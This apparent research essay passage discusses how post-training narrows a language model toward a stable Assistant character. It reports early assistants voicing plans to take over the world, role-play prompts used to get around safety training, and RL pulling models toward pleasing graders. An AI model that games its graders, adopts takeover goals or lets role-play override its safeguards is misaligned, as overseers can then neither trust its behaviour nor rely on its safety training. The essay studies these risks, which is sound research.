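$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{post-training}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{human text}}.$$

The second term covers forum posts and letters to editors that assistant training doesn't include, whereas a KL penalty usually applies only to the training prompts. The second term should therefore make erasure less likely, at least for characters who appear often in the text. It may help less with steerability. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that when a model can easily tell its training tasks apart, mixing them can teach it a separate policy for each. A model might then still write newspaper letters in the farmer's voice but answer as the Assistant whenever a user asks for the farmer in a chat.

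### Role models in pretraining text

Developers can also add text that describes how a good AI behaves, which would strengthen the Assistant as an anchor without widening the model's repertoire of characters. Marks and colleagues point out that a model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, so it may draw on the AIs in its pretraining text, many of them fictional villains. Assistants at this stage sometimes announce plans to take over the world and make paperclips, a goal that comes from stories about AI and that no developer would reward.

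Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), who varied how much of the pretraining text described AI behaving badly or well. After post-training, the assistant behaved worse when more of the text described bad behaviour, and better when more of it described good behaviour. The effect of the pretraining text therefore survived at least that amount of post-training. Much heavier RL might erode the effect or amplify it. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates amplification with "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which RL strengthens behaviours that are already common when it begins. In that case, a model's character just before RL would matter a great deal.

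A good role model for an AI may not be very human. Marks and colleagues want the Assistant to accept being switched off, cope without lasting memories and cooperate with many copies of itself. Few people in novels or on forums have had to do this. Developers who write these traits into stories are extending human characters in a direction they have chosen, so the model is anchored partly to human text and partly to its developers' own writing.

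### The case for keeping only a stable Assistant

One could reasonably object that a wide range of characters is the wrong thing to preserve. The base model's characters include swindlers, violent extremists and people who enjoy cruelty. Developers narrow the range on purpose, because a hospital doesn't want its chatbot to answer even one patient in a thousand like an angry forum user. People can also use hidden characters to get around safety training, as the harmful role-play prompts in the *Assistant Axis* experiments showed. Activation capping made those prompts less effective, which suggests that the model's distance from the Assistant character was part of the problem.

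There is also evidence that developers can make a good Assistant stable. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) used RL to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted under adversarial prompts. So RL can strengthen an Assistant's character as well as pull it towards pleasing the grader. Højmark and colleagues' results leave one doubt, because a model that had learned to please graders might also do well on such benchmarks. Swapping the grader's apparent preferences could help settle it.

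But serving people well requires understanding those who disagree with the Assistant. In Ziaei's survey test, GPT-4o's simulated Kenyans all rejected wife-beating. A charity that relied on them while trying to reduce domestic violence in Kenya would conclude that it had nobody to persuade. An official testing a new farm scheme on a simulated farmer would be similarly misled if the farmer always responded reasonably to late payments.

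In the surveys, post-trained models often state the spread of opinion much more accurately than they reproduce it one person at a time. This partly supports the argument that a narrow Assistant is enough because it only needs to know about other people, not speak as them. But the official who knows that 30% of farmers oppose a scheme still doesn't know which clause they will object to, or what would change their minds. To work that out, the model has to represent how one person's experience, loyalties and grievances lead to an opinion.

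These aims conflict less than they appear to. Keeping the Assistant stable means that it remains the default character and makes the decisions, while understanding other people only requires that the model can portray them faithfully when asked. The experiments with one-sided training suggest that developers can achieve both if they train gently. Villains remain difficult because a model that can explain to a moderator how an extremist recruits teenagers can probably also write the recruiter's messages. Developers therefore have to decide who may ask for that character, and accept that some people will get around the restriction.
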